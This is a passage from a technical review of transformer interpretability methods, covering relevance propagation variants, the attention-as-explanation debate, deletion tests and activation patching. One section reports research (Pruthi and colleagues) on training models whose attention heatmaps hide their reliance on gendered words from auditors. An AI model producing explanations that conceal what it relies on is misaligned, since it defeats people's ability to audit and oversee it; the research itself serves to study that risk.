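| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | −0.42 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | −0.06 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 1.74 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 1.76 |

On both Llama tasks, rollout did worse than a random order. AttnLRP scored highest in every column, but the reasons for its lead over CP-LRP varied by task. On images, nearly all of the lead came from the γ-rule, a variant of the proportional rule that favours positive contributions and reduces noise; adding that rule to CP-LRP almost closed the gap. On question answering, the difference of 0.02 was well within the margin of error. Only the two Llama results suggest that sending relevance to the queries and keys made a substantial difference.

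AttnLRP also scores hidden units, because its backward pass has to compute their relevance on the way to the input. Achtibat and colleagues gave the language model Phi-1.5 a prompt about where the ice bear lives, which it completed with "Arctic". A unit in layer 17 had high relevance, and the sentences that activated it most were about cold. When the researchers switched that unit off and strongly amplified another, found with a prompt about sugar, the model placed ice bears in a candy store.

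In this experiment, relevance guided the choice of units to change, and the intervention provided the causal evidence. But the intervention changed both units at once, so the result doesn't show how much the "cold" unit mattered. Amplifying the "sugar" unit alone might have been enough.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, can be computed as a modified gradient. The implementation writes each product as the sum of two identical halves and treats one as a constant, which halves the gradient without changing the output. It ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. Relevance patching later used such modified gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses them to score the inputs of forecasting models.

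### Relevance for positions

A transformer also needs information about the order of its tokens. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others, including the Llama family, use rotary encodings, which rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on its position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman, Chefer and Wolf, NeurIPS 2025) argues that earlier LRP methods lose the relevance that belongs to position.

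They apply the proportional rule to the sum of the token and position vectors. If the token contributes 3 and its position contributes 1 to an entry with relevance 8, the token gets 6 of that relevance and the position gets 2. A heatmap that counts only the token's 6 breaks conservation. This doesn't necessarily affect every earlier result, because Ali and colleagues used the combined vector as their input and so kept the position's share without separating it from the token's.

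For rotary encodings, each layer's rotation receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. Bakish and colleagues built on AttnLRP because it sends relevance to queries and keys, whereas CP-LRP would leave none for the rotation to receive.

They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on IMDB reviews and restored tokens in order of relevance, as Ali and colleagues had done. Adding position relevance to AttnLRP raised the area under the curve from 0.779 to 0.796. Position relevance alone scored 0.771, almost as much as AttnLRP. On vision transformers of three sizes, the new heatmaps were always better at identifying unimportant patches but slightly worse at identifying the most important ones in half of the comparisons.

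Restoring conservation does not fully explain the gains. Bakish and colleagues score each token by adding up only the positive relevance, keeping each layer's positional part separate, so the scores no longer sum to the logit. When they removed this way of collecting positional relevance, the Llama 2 score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. If a heatmap combines a token's two kinds of relevance into one colour, the reader can't tell whether the word or its position in the sentence mattered.

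### One function, two heatmaps

You et al. found a more basic problem with dividing products equally. For example, if y = x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, then y = 24, which a program can compute as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃).

With (x₁x₂)x₃, the two factors in the last multiplication, x₁x₂ and x₃, get 12 each. The 12 for x₁x₂ is then split equally between x₁ and x₂, so the relevances are (6, 6, 12). With x₁(x₂x₃), the same steps give (12, 6, 6). The most relevant input changes from x₃ to x₁, although the function and its gradients are the same. If the program multiplied all three numbers in one step, AttnLRP's rule would give 8 to each. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every input under any grouping, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero.

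An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives identical scores for identical functions. To measure how far AttnLRP departs from this in a trained network, You et al. built two small attention models without a softmax. One multiplies queries by keys first, and the other keys by values. The models share their weights and classify handwritten digits identically, but their AttnLRP heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.79. The heatmaps' correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

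Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, passed the invariance test by giving identical heatmaps for both models. But those heatmaps had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so passing the test doesn't make a heatmap faithful.

How much this matters for an ordinary transformer is debatable, because the softmax between the two products prevents regrouping them in this way. A researcher who studies mechanisms might also argue that the two programs differ, since only one computes x₁x₂ as an intermediate step. That would justify different scores for the intermediate steps, but it doesn't clearly explain why x₃ should matter twice as much as x₁ in one program and half as much in the other, when removing either input has the same effect in both programs.

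Two ways of writing the same function can produce different LRP heatmaps, and this problem may become more common as software applies LRP automatically. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the LRP rules to the graph of elementary operations that a deep-learning library records during a forward pass. That graph depends on how the code is written, so the heatmap still can too.

### Two tests, two rankings

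Arras and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on AttnLRP, had already found that no LRP variant was best for every model. They took 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, explained the difference between the two logits, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was among them in 88% of cases with AttnLRP and 69% with CP-LRP. On the small GPT-2 model, CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP (74% against 71%), but both did worse than ALTI-Logit (87%), which extends ALTI to divide up the logit. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between models.

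The test assumes that a model which picks the right verb must have relied on the subject, and it depends on labelling the subject correctly. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on one measure from about 0.60 to 0.81, a larger change than many of the gaps between methods.

You et al. compared the variants on BERT models fine-tuned for film reviews, using two measures of success. The first is the correlation between a heatmap and leave-one-out scores, which they got by masking one token at a time. The second is a deletion score like that of Achtibat et al., which measures the gap between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first.

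| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlated much more closely with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP had a slightly higher deletion score. You et al. describe this split as general, but on IMDB CP-LRP led on both measures, though its lead in correlation was negligible.

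You et al. attribute AttnLRP's weaker correlation mainly to its softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the current attention scores, whereas removing a token is a large change. The comparison with CP-LRP can't isolate the effect of that rule, because CP-LRP also gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. The layer-by-layer results are also mixed. On SST, holding attention constant in only the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, better than holding it constant in every layer. On IMDB, the best result, 0.30, came from holding it constant in the early and middle layers, while holding it constant in only the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20.

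The most informative row is the one for leave-one-out itself. By definition it agrees perfectly with leave-one-out, yet both LRP variants beat it on the deletion score, by about two to one on IMDB. The two measures must therefore reward different things. (On IMDB they also differ in scale, because the deletion test removed tokens in blocks of 16.)

Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "moving", and either word is enough for a positive verdict. Removing only one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. LRP may give half the relevance to each and rank them at the top. A deletion test then removes both words early, the verdict is no longer positive, and LRP gets a high score. LRP's heatmap correctly identifies the words that jointly support the verdict, and leave-one-out correctly shows that neither is necessary on its own.

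A benchmark should match the claim the heatmap has to support. If an auditor wants to know whether a decision would have changed without one particular word, agreement with leave-one-out is the better measure. Deletion curves are better for finding a group of words that together sustain the decision. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP with cumulative deletion, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of removing one token. Relevance patching estimates the effect of replacing a single activation, so it depends on the kind of agreement that leave-one-out measures.

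## Tests of whether heatmaps track causes

Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.9 on token A and 0.1 on token B. At full weight, A's value would add 0 to the answer's score and B's would add 10. The head therefore adds 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the score. All of that comes from B, but a heatmap of the attention weights shows A with nine times B's weight.

A researcher can test whether A matters in at least two ways. The first is to set A's value to zero, which leaves the output at 1, so A seems to have no effect. The second is to mask A so that the head cannot attend to it, then rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This raises B's weight to 1 and the output to 10. Both results are correct, but zeroing the value measures only what the head copies from A, while masking also measures how much attention A draws away from B.

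The heatmap is misleading either way, because a reader would take A to be the reason for the answer when A either has no effect or lowers the answer's score. But the example also raises a problem for replacing heatmaps with experiments, since A's measured effect depends on which intervention the researcher chooses.

### The 2019 dispute over attention

Researchers first debated whether attention explains a model's predictions by studying text classifiers that were not transformers. Most used a recurrent network that read the text word by word in both directions, so each word's vector also carried information about neighbouring words. An attention layer then averaged these vectors, and the model made its prediction from the average.

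In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. On film-review sentences, attention had an average rank correlation of about 0.39 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out scores. On posts about hockey or baseball, both correlations were below 0.15. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to 0.69 on the reviews and about 0.65 on the posts. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from mixing words together before the attention layer, a problem that rollout tries to correct in transformers.

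They then kept the rest of the model fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference, even when one word had received most of the attention. However, it changed the output a lot when the model had found diabetes in hospital notes, perhaps because a few words in those notes are decisive. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

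Shuffling attention weights can leave the output unchanged. If A and B in the example above both added 5, the output would be 5 under any weights. A recurrent network that spreads the same information over many positions comes close to this.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test. They checked only whether the weights ranked the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by their effect on the decision. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest, as in the masking experiment above. Without rescaling, the weighted average of the vectors would shrink towards zero in a way the model had never encountered in training.

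Serrano and Smith tested models that attend to the sentences of a document. Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the model's decision more often than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed it. They also removed vectors one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without this mixing, ranking by attention generally did as well as ranking by gradient or better.

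Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and chosen new weights separately for every text, so they had not shown that any one model could produce them. The tasks also made alternative weights easy to find, because a film review in their data averages 179 words and the model only outputs a single number, which many different weightings can produce.

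Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. On one news task, making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms) only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped that dataset because a model that does as well without attention is a poor test case. On the diabetes notes, the same change lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

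Next they trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. On the diabetes task, one such model had the same F1 score as the original. On average, its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.015, while its attention differed by 0.409 out of a maximum of 0.69. So a single model can give nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, although the text-by-text search had greatly exaggerated how much the attention could vary. This may also be true only of simple classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it did not produce different attention.

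In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave attention weights to a small network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, the network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. They concluded that the original model's attention captures real information about how words relate to the prediction. They thought attention could still provide a plausible explanation of a decision, but advised caution for researchers looking for the one faithful explanation.

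The small network's results show that the weights are useful for the task, but not that the original model's prediction depended on them. The specially trained models don't settle that question either, because they have their own parameters and each one's attention could be faithful to its own computation. Serrano and Smith's removals are more direct evidence because they changed the weights that a model had used. They suggest that a high attention weight is a noisy sign of influence, and that attention is a poor way to find the smallest set of inputs behind a decision.

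### Attention that hides what a model uses

All of these models except Wiegreffe and Pinter's alternatives had learned their attention through ordinary training. But a developer may want to hide from an auditor which words a model relies on. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can train models to put very little attention on chosen words while still relying on them, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

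In one task, Pruthi and colleagues had models tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. Three graduate students looked at heatmaps and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender and were about 96% accurate. Their average trust in the heatmaps fell only from 3.00 to 2.67 out of 4. Three people is a tiny sample, but the demonstration does not depend on it much, because the accuracy scores showed that the models were still using the gendered words hidden from the heatmaps.

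Recurrent networks got round the restriction by passing information about the sensitive words to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. A model that couldn't do this made the sensitive words' vectors longer, so that even a tiny attention weight gave them a large contribution. These results don't suggest that ordinary training produces such models, but they mean that low attention to a sensitive word doesn't rule out that the model uses it.

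### Removing whole heads

Experiments on transformers soon moved from single weights to whole heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros in an English-to-French translation model. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and in four of those cases quality improved.

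Removing heads together suggested that at least some of the other 88 heads matter. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model, and 40% from a BERT model, with no noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply after that. Many heads seem to be dispensable only while others remain to do similar work. Leave-one-out has the same difficulty when either of two words is enough for a verdict, as does any method that changes one component at a time, including activation patching.

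*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* removed far more heads from an English-to-Russian model. Translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on the 100-point BLEU scale when 38 of the 48 encoder heads were removed. The two results are hard to compare because this encoder kept training as it lost heads, so the remaining heads could have learned to do some of what the removed heads did.

The heads that remained longest during removal had recognisable attention patterns. Some attended almost always to an adjacent word, and others linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Before any heads were removed, those with the sharpest attention tended to rank as most important under relevance propagation. The clear exception was a first-layer head that attended to the rarest words in a sentence, which was the most relevant in its layer even though its attention was spread out.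 Kadem and Zheng report in their survey that the heads attending to adjacent words were among the least important, which is the opposite of the original finding.

Attention patterns therefore showed fairly well which heads mattered in this model, even though attention weights are a poor guide to which words matter. But the findings undercut rollout's assumption that all the heads in a layer matter equally.

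### The faithfulness violation test

Much of the 2019 evidence came from recurrent models and did not test rollout, which appeared in 2020. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared rollout with other methods on VisualBERT and LXMERT. These two transformers answer questions about images, and they take the words of the question and regions of the image as inputs.

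One test focuses on the direction of an input's effect, which heatmaps with only positive scores cannot show. It removes the input with the largest score and checks whether the model's confidence in its original answer moves in the direction implied by the score's sign. If the score is positive, confidence should fall, and the example counts as a violation if confidence rises.

They also used four existing measures, which ignore direction or average it over many inputs.

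| Measure | Random scores | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout | Attention × gradient, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate (lower is better) | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.434 | 0.212 |
| Area under the performance curve as the highest-scoring inputs are removed, up to 90% (lower is better) | 0.581 | 0.477 | 0.533 | 0.451 |
| Sufficiency: confidence lost when only the highest-scoring inputs remain (lower is better) | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
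| Comprehensiveness: confidence lost when the highest-scoring inputs are removed (higher is better) | 0.028 | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.318 |
| Rank correlation between the size of the scores and the size of the effects of removal (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.360 | 0.105 | 0.434 |

Rollout did worse than the last layer's raw attention on everything except the violation rate, where it was slightly better. On sufficiency it was no better than random scores. Its violation rate was about 43%, meaning that in about 43% of examples, removing the input it ranked highest made the model more confident in its answer. The rate for random scores was about 47%. The methods that did best on this test multiply attention or relevance by a gradient, which gives them information about the direction of an input's effect. Chefer and colleagues' combination of relevance, gradients and rollout had a violation rate of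 26.5%.

These results look inconsistent with rollout's success on verb number, where it matched blank-out scores far better than the last layer's raw attention did. Part of the explanation is that the last layer of that small model had nearly uniform attention weights, which made it a weak baseline. The last layer was a stronger baseline in the image models.

The tasks also differ greatly. Abnar and Zuidema's small model handles only text, while VisualBERT and LXMERT combine words with image regions, and LXMERT has attention between the two. Rollout's fixed assumptions about heads and residual connections could be roughly right for the text model and badly wrong for the other two.

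The direction of an input's effect can explain only part of rollout's failure in the image models. Rollout could rank "article" and "systems" correctly by the size of their effects and still fail the violation test, if the model got the verb right in spite of "systems". That would explain a high violation rate alongside a good ranking, but in the image models rollout also ranked inputs poorly. With only two models and one kind of task, the results are a weak basis for predicting how rollout would do on a text generator. They do show that its performance on verb number doesn't carry over to transformers in general.

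### A correct ranking and the steps behind it

A heatmap could avoid all of these errors and still not explain how the model computes its answer. If a heatmap of the Colosseum prompt gave every word exactly its leave-one-out score, "Colosseum" would presumably score highest. That would be true whether early MLP layers retrieved the city at the token "um" and a later head copied it to the end of the prompt, or the model first moved the landmark's identity to the last position and retrieved the city there.

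The heatmap is the same for these two routes because it scores only inputs, and better weights or a better propagation rule would not change that. To tell the routes apart, a researcher has to look at activations inside the model, for example by replacing the vector at "um" at different depths and checking when the answer stops changing. A better scoring method could fix wrong rankings, but finding the missing steps requires something other than an input heatmap.

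### Inputs the model has never seen

A poor score on a deletion test may also result from a flaw in the test. Removing "Colosseum" leaves "The is in the city of", which would rarely appear in a language model's training data. The probability of "Rome" would certainly fall, but the broken sentence could cause some of that drop. Masking large parts of an image creates the same problem. A method can then score well by selecting the inputs whose removal causes the most disruption, whether or not the model was using them as evidence.

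Serrano and Smith's rescaling was one attempt to keep the model in conditions like those it was trained on. Liu and colleagues instead removed inputs in three ways: cutting the token out, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token (a vector of zeros for image regions). They then averaged the results, which makes the measurement depend less on any one procedure. But as the example with A and B shows, different removals can have different effects for good reasons, and their average may not describe any experiment a researcher would want to run.

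Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices of this kind. If S is the set of inputs that remain, two common ways to define the output without the others are

$$v_1(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\right],\qquad v_2(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

In v₁, the researcher replaces removed inputs with reference values x′ chosen without regard to the remaining inputs. In v₂, the replacements are values that tend to occur with the remaining inputs. If "San" is removed from "San Francisco is in the state of", v₁ substitutes an unrelated word, which may disrupt the model's prediction. Under v₂, the replacement is nearly always "San" anyway, so the removal has almost no effect. The definitions agree in general only when the inputs are independent, unlike the words in a sentence.

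In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use training to avoid unfamiliar inputs in masking tests. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring randomly masked tokens. To the model, a mask therefore means that the token at that position is unknown, and a test that masks tokens gives it the kind of input it was trained on.

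This is an improvement, but it ties the test to one definition of absence. A model trained to restore masked words will infer "San" from "Francisco", much as in v₂. Masking doesn't show an auditor what the model would have done with a different word there. The approach also requires training a model for the purpose, so it cannot fix deletion tests on existing models.

### Faithfulness as predicting interventions

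Judging heatmaps by experiments leads easily to defining faithfulness in terms of experiments. Kadem and Zheng describe a faithful explanation as one that correctly predicts how interventions affect the model's behaviour. You et al. took a similar approach earlier, in 2025, when they compared relevance scores with leave-one-out. Madsen and colleagues object that attribution often measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes, which may not match the effect of an intervention that a person cares about. They propose building the model around concepts that a user can turn up or down, so that the explanation refers to the same quantities as the intervention.

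Sarpong and Commey argue that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, measure association relative to a chosen reference and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. This claim seems too broad for experiments inside a network, where a gradient is the exact effect of an infinitesimal change to an activation, but it is a fair warning against treating that gradient as the effect of a large change, such as removing a word.

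The newer definition is easier to test than "the model's actual reasoning process", but it is incomplete unless it names an intervention. In the opening example, if a researcher zeroes one token's value, the scores that correctly predict the drop in output are 0 for A and 1 for B. If the researcher instead masks the token and rescales the remaining weights, the correct scores are −9 and 1. The attention weights, 0.9 and 0.1, match neither pair. An explanation can therefore be faithful for one experiment and unfaithful for another, even on the same head and prompt.

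Accurate causal claims can also mislead people. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already recast faithfulness as accurately attributing causes to a model, and they found this insufficient. They examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and another predicts from those words alone. The selected words are the only ones the predictor received, but a reader will naturally assume that their meaning led to the answer.

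However, the selecting component could make the decision itself and encode it in the positions it highlights, for instance the start of a text for one answer and the end for the other. To test for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict each system's answer from the positions of the highlights alone. On a news task with four possible topics, the classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, but an auditor could know exactly which words reached the predictor and still be wrong about why it gave its answer.

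## Activation patching

The swap that made a model place the Colosseum in Paris is an example of activation patching. Researchers using this method make several choices, some of which change the conclusion.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a model should complete with "Rome" and "Paris". To find the activations that carry the landmark's identity to the answer, a researcher would:

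1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and store its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt and record the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". This is the corrupted run.
3. Run it on the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored value from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Rome".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions.

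The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The results fill a grid with a row for each position and a column for each layer. When coloured in, the grid looks much like a heatmap, but each cell shows the result of an experiment on an internal activation. Because each cell needs its own run of the model, researchers later turned to gradient estimates.

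For an activation n, the effect of patching is

$$E(n)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\left[\,m\big(x\mid do(n:=n(x'))\big)-m(x)\,\right]$$

Here x is the prompt that receives the patch, x′ is the prompt that supplies it, and n(x′) is the activation's value in the run on x′. The metric m measures the output, and the outer expectation averages over pairs of prompts.

A common metric is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

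$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)}=0.5$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores in between can be misleading, because a patch that erased the model's information about both cities, leaving their logits equal, would give a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two logits separately, to see whether the "Rome" logit rose or the "Paris" logit only fell.

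### Three routes to the same experiment

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable. For example, a drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which also affects their health. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias by treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

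Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. A neuron's indirect effect is the change in the ratio when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the neuron is given the value it had with "man". The direct effect is the change when the prompt uses "man" but the neuron is held at the value it had with "nurse".

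"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" tested attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", replacing "she" with "he" and transferring the attention weights from the altered sentence to the original. In GPT-2 small, intervening on just 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, cancelling some of what the rest contributed.

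These experiments changed the attention weights that an attention map displays, and their results partly agreed with evidence from the maps. One of the heads with the largest effects was one that Vig had already linked to pronouns by looking at its attention pattern.

Geiger and colleagues developed the same operation under another name, the interchange intervention, to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher might propose that the model first looks up the landmark's city and then prints it, and that a certain activation holds the city in between. For each pair of prompts, the researcher swaps the city in the algorithm to get a predicted answer, then swaps the activation in the network, which should give the same answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which the two answers match. This is a harder test than ordinary accuracy.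 *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that gets every ordinary input right but fails some of the swaps, so it does not implement the proposed algorithm in the proposed place.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) made patching widely known through a version called causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, such as "The Space Needle", instead of using a second prompt, and then restores individual activations to their clean values.

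In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

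### Which run receives the patch

Meng and colleagues put clean values into a corrupted run, which researchers often call denoising. In the reverse method, noising, researchers put corrupted values into a clean run to find which replacements break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it.

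The two can give opposite results. Suppose two heads, A and B, help produce "Rome", the corrupted prompt consists of random words with no landmark, and the researcher patches only A.

| How the heads combine | Clean value of A into the corrupted run | Corrupted value of A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough (OR) | "Rome" returns | No change, because B still supplies the answer |
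| Both heads are needed (AND) | No change, because B is still corrupted | "Rome" disappears |

A researcher who patches one head at a time will find both A and B by denoising in the OR case, but neither in the AND case. Noising gives the opposite results. Patching A and B together would reveal them in either case, but the researcher has to know which heads to pair, and 144 heads make 10,296 pairs.

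The direction of patching matters less when both prompts pose the same task, as the Colosseum and Louvre prompts do, because either one could be the clean prompt. If a dataset contains every pair in both orders, denoising and noising are the same set of experiments with the labels swapped.

Denoising can also miss earlier components that a circuit needs, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its value from the clean run already reflects the effects of earlier components. Restoring an activation can therefore recover the answer even if little of the computation happened there. In the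 extreme case, restoring the residual stream at the last position after the final layer gives a score of 1 on any task.

Suppose that copying one activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run makes the model answer "Rome". Giving that activation its Colosseum value was enough to change the answer, with the rest of the Louvre run computing as usual. This result is exact, but it holds only for this pair of prompts, this activation and this value. The model may not need the activation when it processes the Colosseum prompt normally, because another component may supply the same information. The result also doesn't show where the model retrieved the city, since the activation may only have passed it along.

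Researchers can learn more by patching in the other direction, and by repeating the patch across layers and many prompt pairs, which Lincroft and colleagues describe as normal research practice.

A patch that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret, because the patched component may still carry information that the answer requires. In the AND case, head A carries such information, but patching it alone has no effect. This is a counterexample to what is probably the standard reading of a failed patch in 2026, given by Lincroft and colleagues, that the relevant information was somewhere else.

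### How the corruption changes the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated well-known patching experiments with different settings to test whether the conclusions held. They compared adding random noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, with swapping the subject for a similar one, as in the Colosseum and Louvre prompts.

The factual recall experiment used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. When the subject was corrupted with noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. When the subject was swapped for another, the peak was hard to see, and across several settings it was between a fifth and a half as high as with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping produced the sharper peak.

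Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model into states it never entered during training, and they looked for signs of this in a task about names. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the right name and copy it. In ordinary runs, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads behaved normally and attended to "John". When they added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

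A group of earlier heads determines which name the copying heads avoid. Restoring these earlier heads after a swap fully recovered the clean logit difference (a normalised score of 1.04), but restoring them after noise recovered only about half of it (0.49). The noise had apparently also disrupted the copying heads in a way that restoring their usual input could not repair.

Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens wherever a suitable swap exists. They acknowledge that the evidence for the explanation is tentative, but the recommendation is sensible even without it, because a swap gives the researcher a specific alternative answer to compare against. The same concern applies to replacing activations with zeros, as it did to deletion tests of heatmaps.

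The choice of word to corrupt also affects which heads patching finds. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three main copying heads, while changing the two names in the opening clause revealed all three with almost every combination of settings. The two corruptions trace different information, because replacing the second "John" changes which name the model should choose, while replacing the opening names changes which names it can copy.

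### How the metric changes the result

The same patch can have a large effect on one metric and almost none on another. Suppose "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, and a component adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If this difference starts at −2, the probability of "Rome" rises from 12% to 50%. If it starts at 4, the probability rises from 98.2% to 99.8%. Measured by probability, the component seems much more important in the first case, even though it changes the logit difference by the same amount in both.

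Zhang and Nanda found that this affects the best-known result of causal tracing, the special role of the subject's last token. They summed the MLP patching effects at that token over all layers and compared the total with that for the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Last token's effect relative to middle tokens, by probability | By logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
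| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token mattered more than the middle tokens under both corruptions when the effect was measured by probability. With logit difference, the last token had only a small lead when subjects were swapped, and the middle tokens mattered more when noise was added. Meng and colleagues used noise and probability. They may well be right that early and middle MLPs take part in recalling facts, but the strong concentration they found at a single token depended partly on how they measured it.

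Using probability as the metric can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name in the "John and Mary" task. After the swap, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the variation among heads. Both heads stood out when the metric was logit difference, which has no lower bound.

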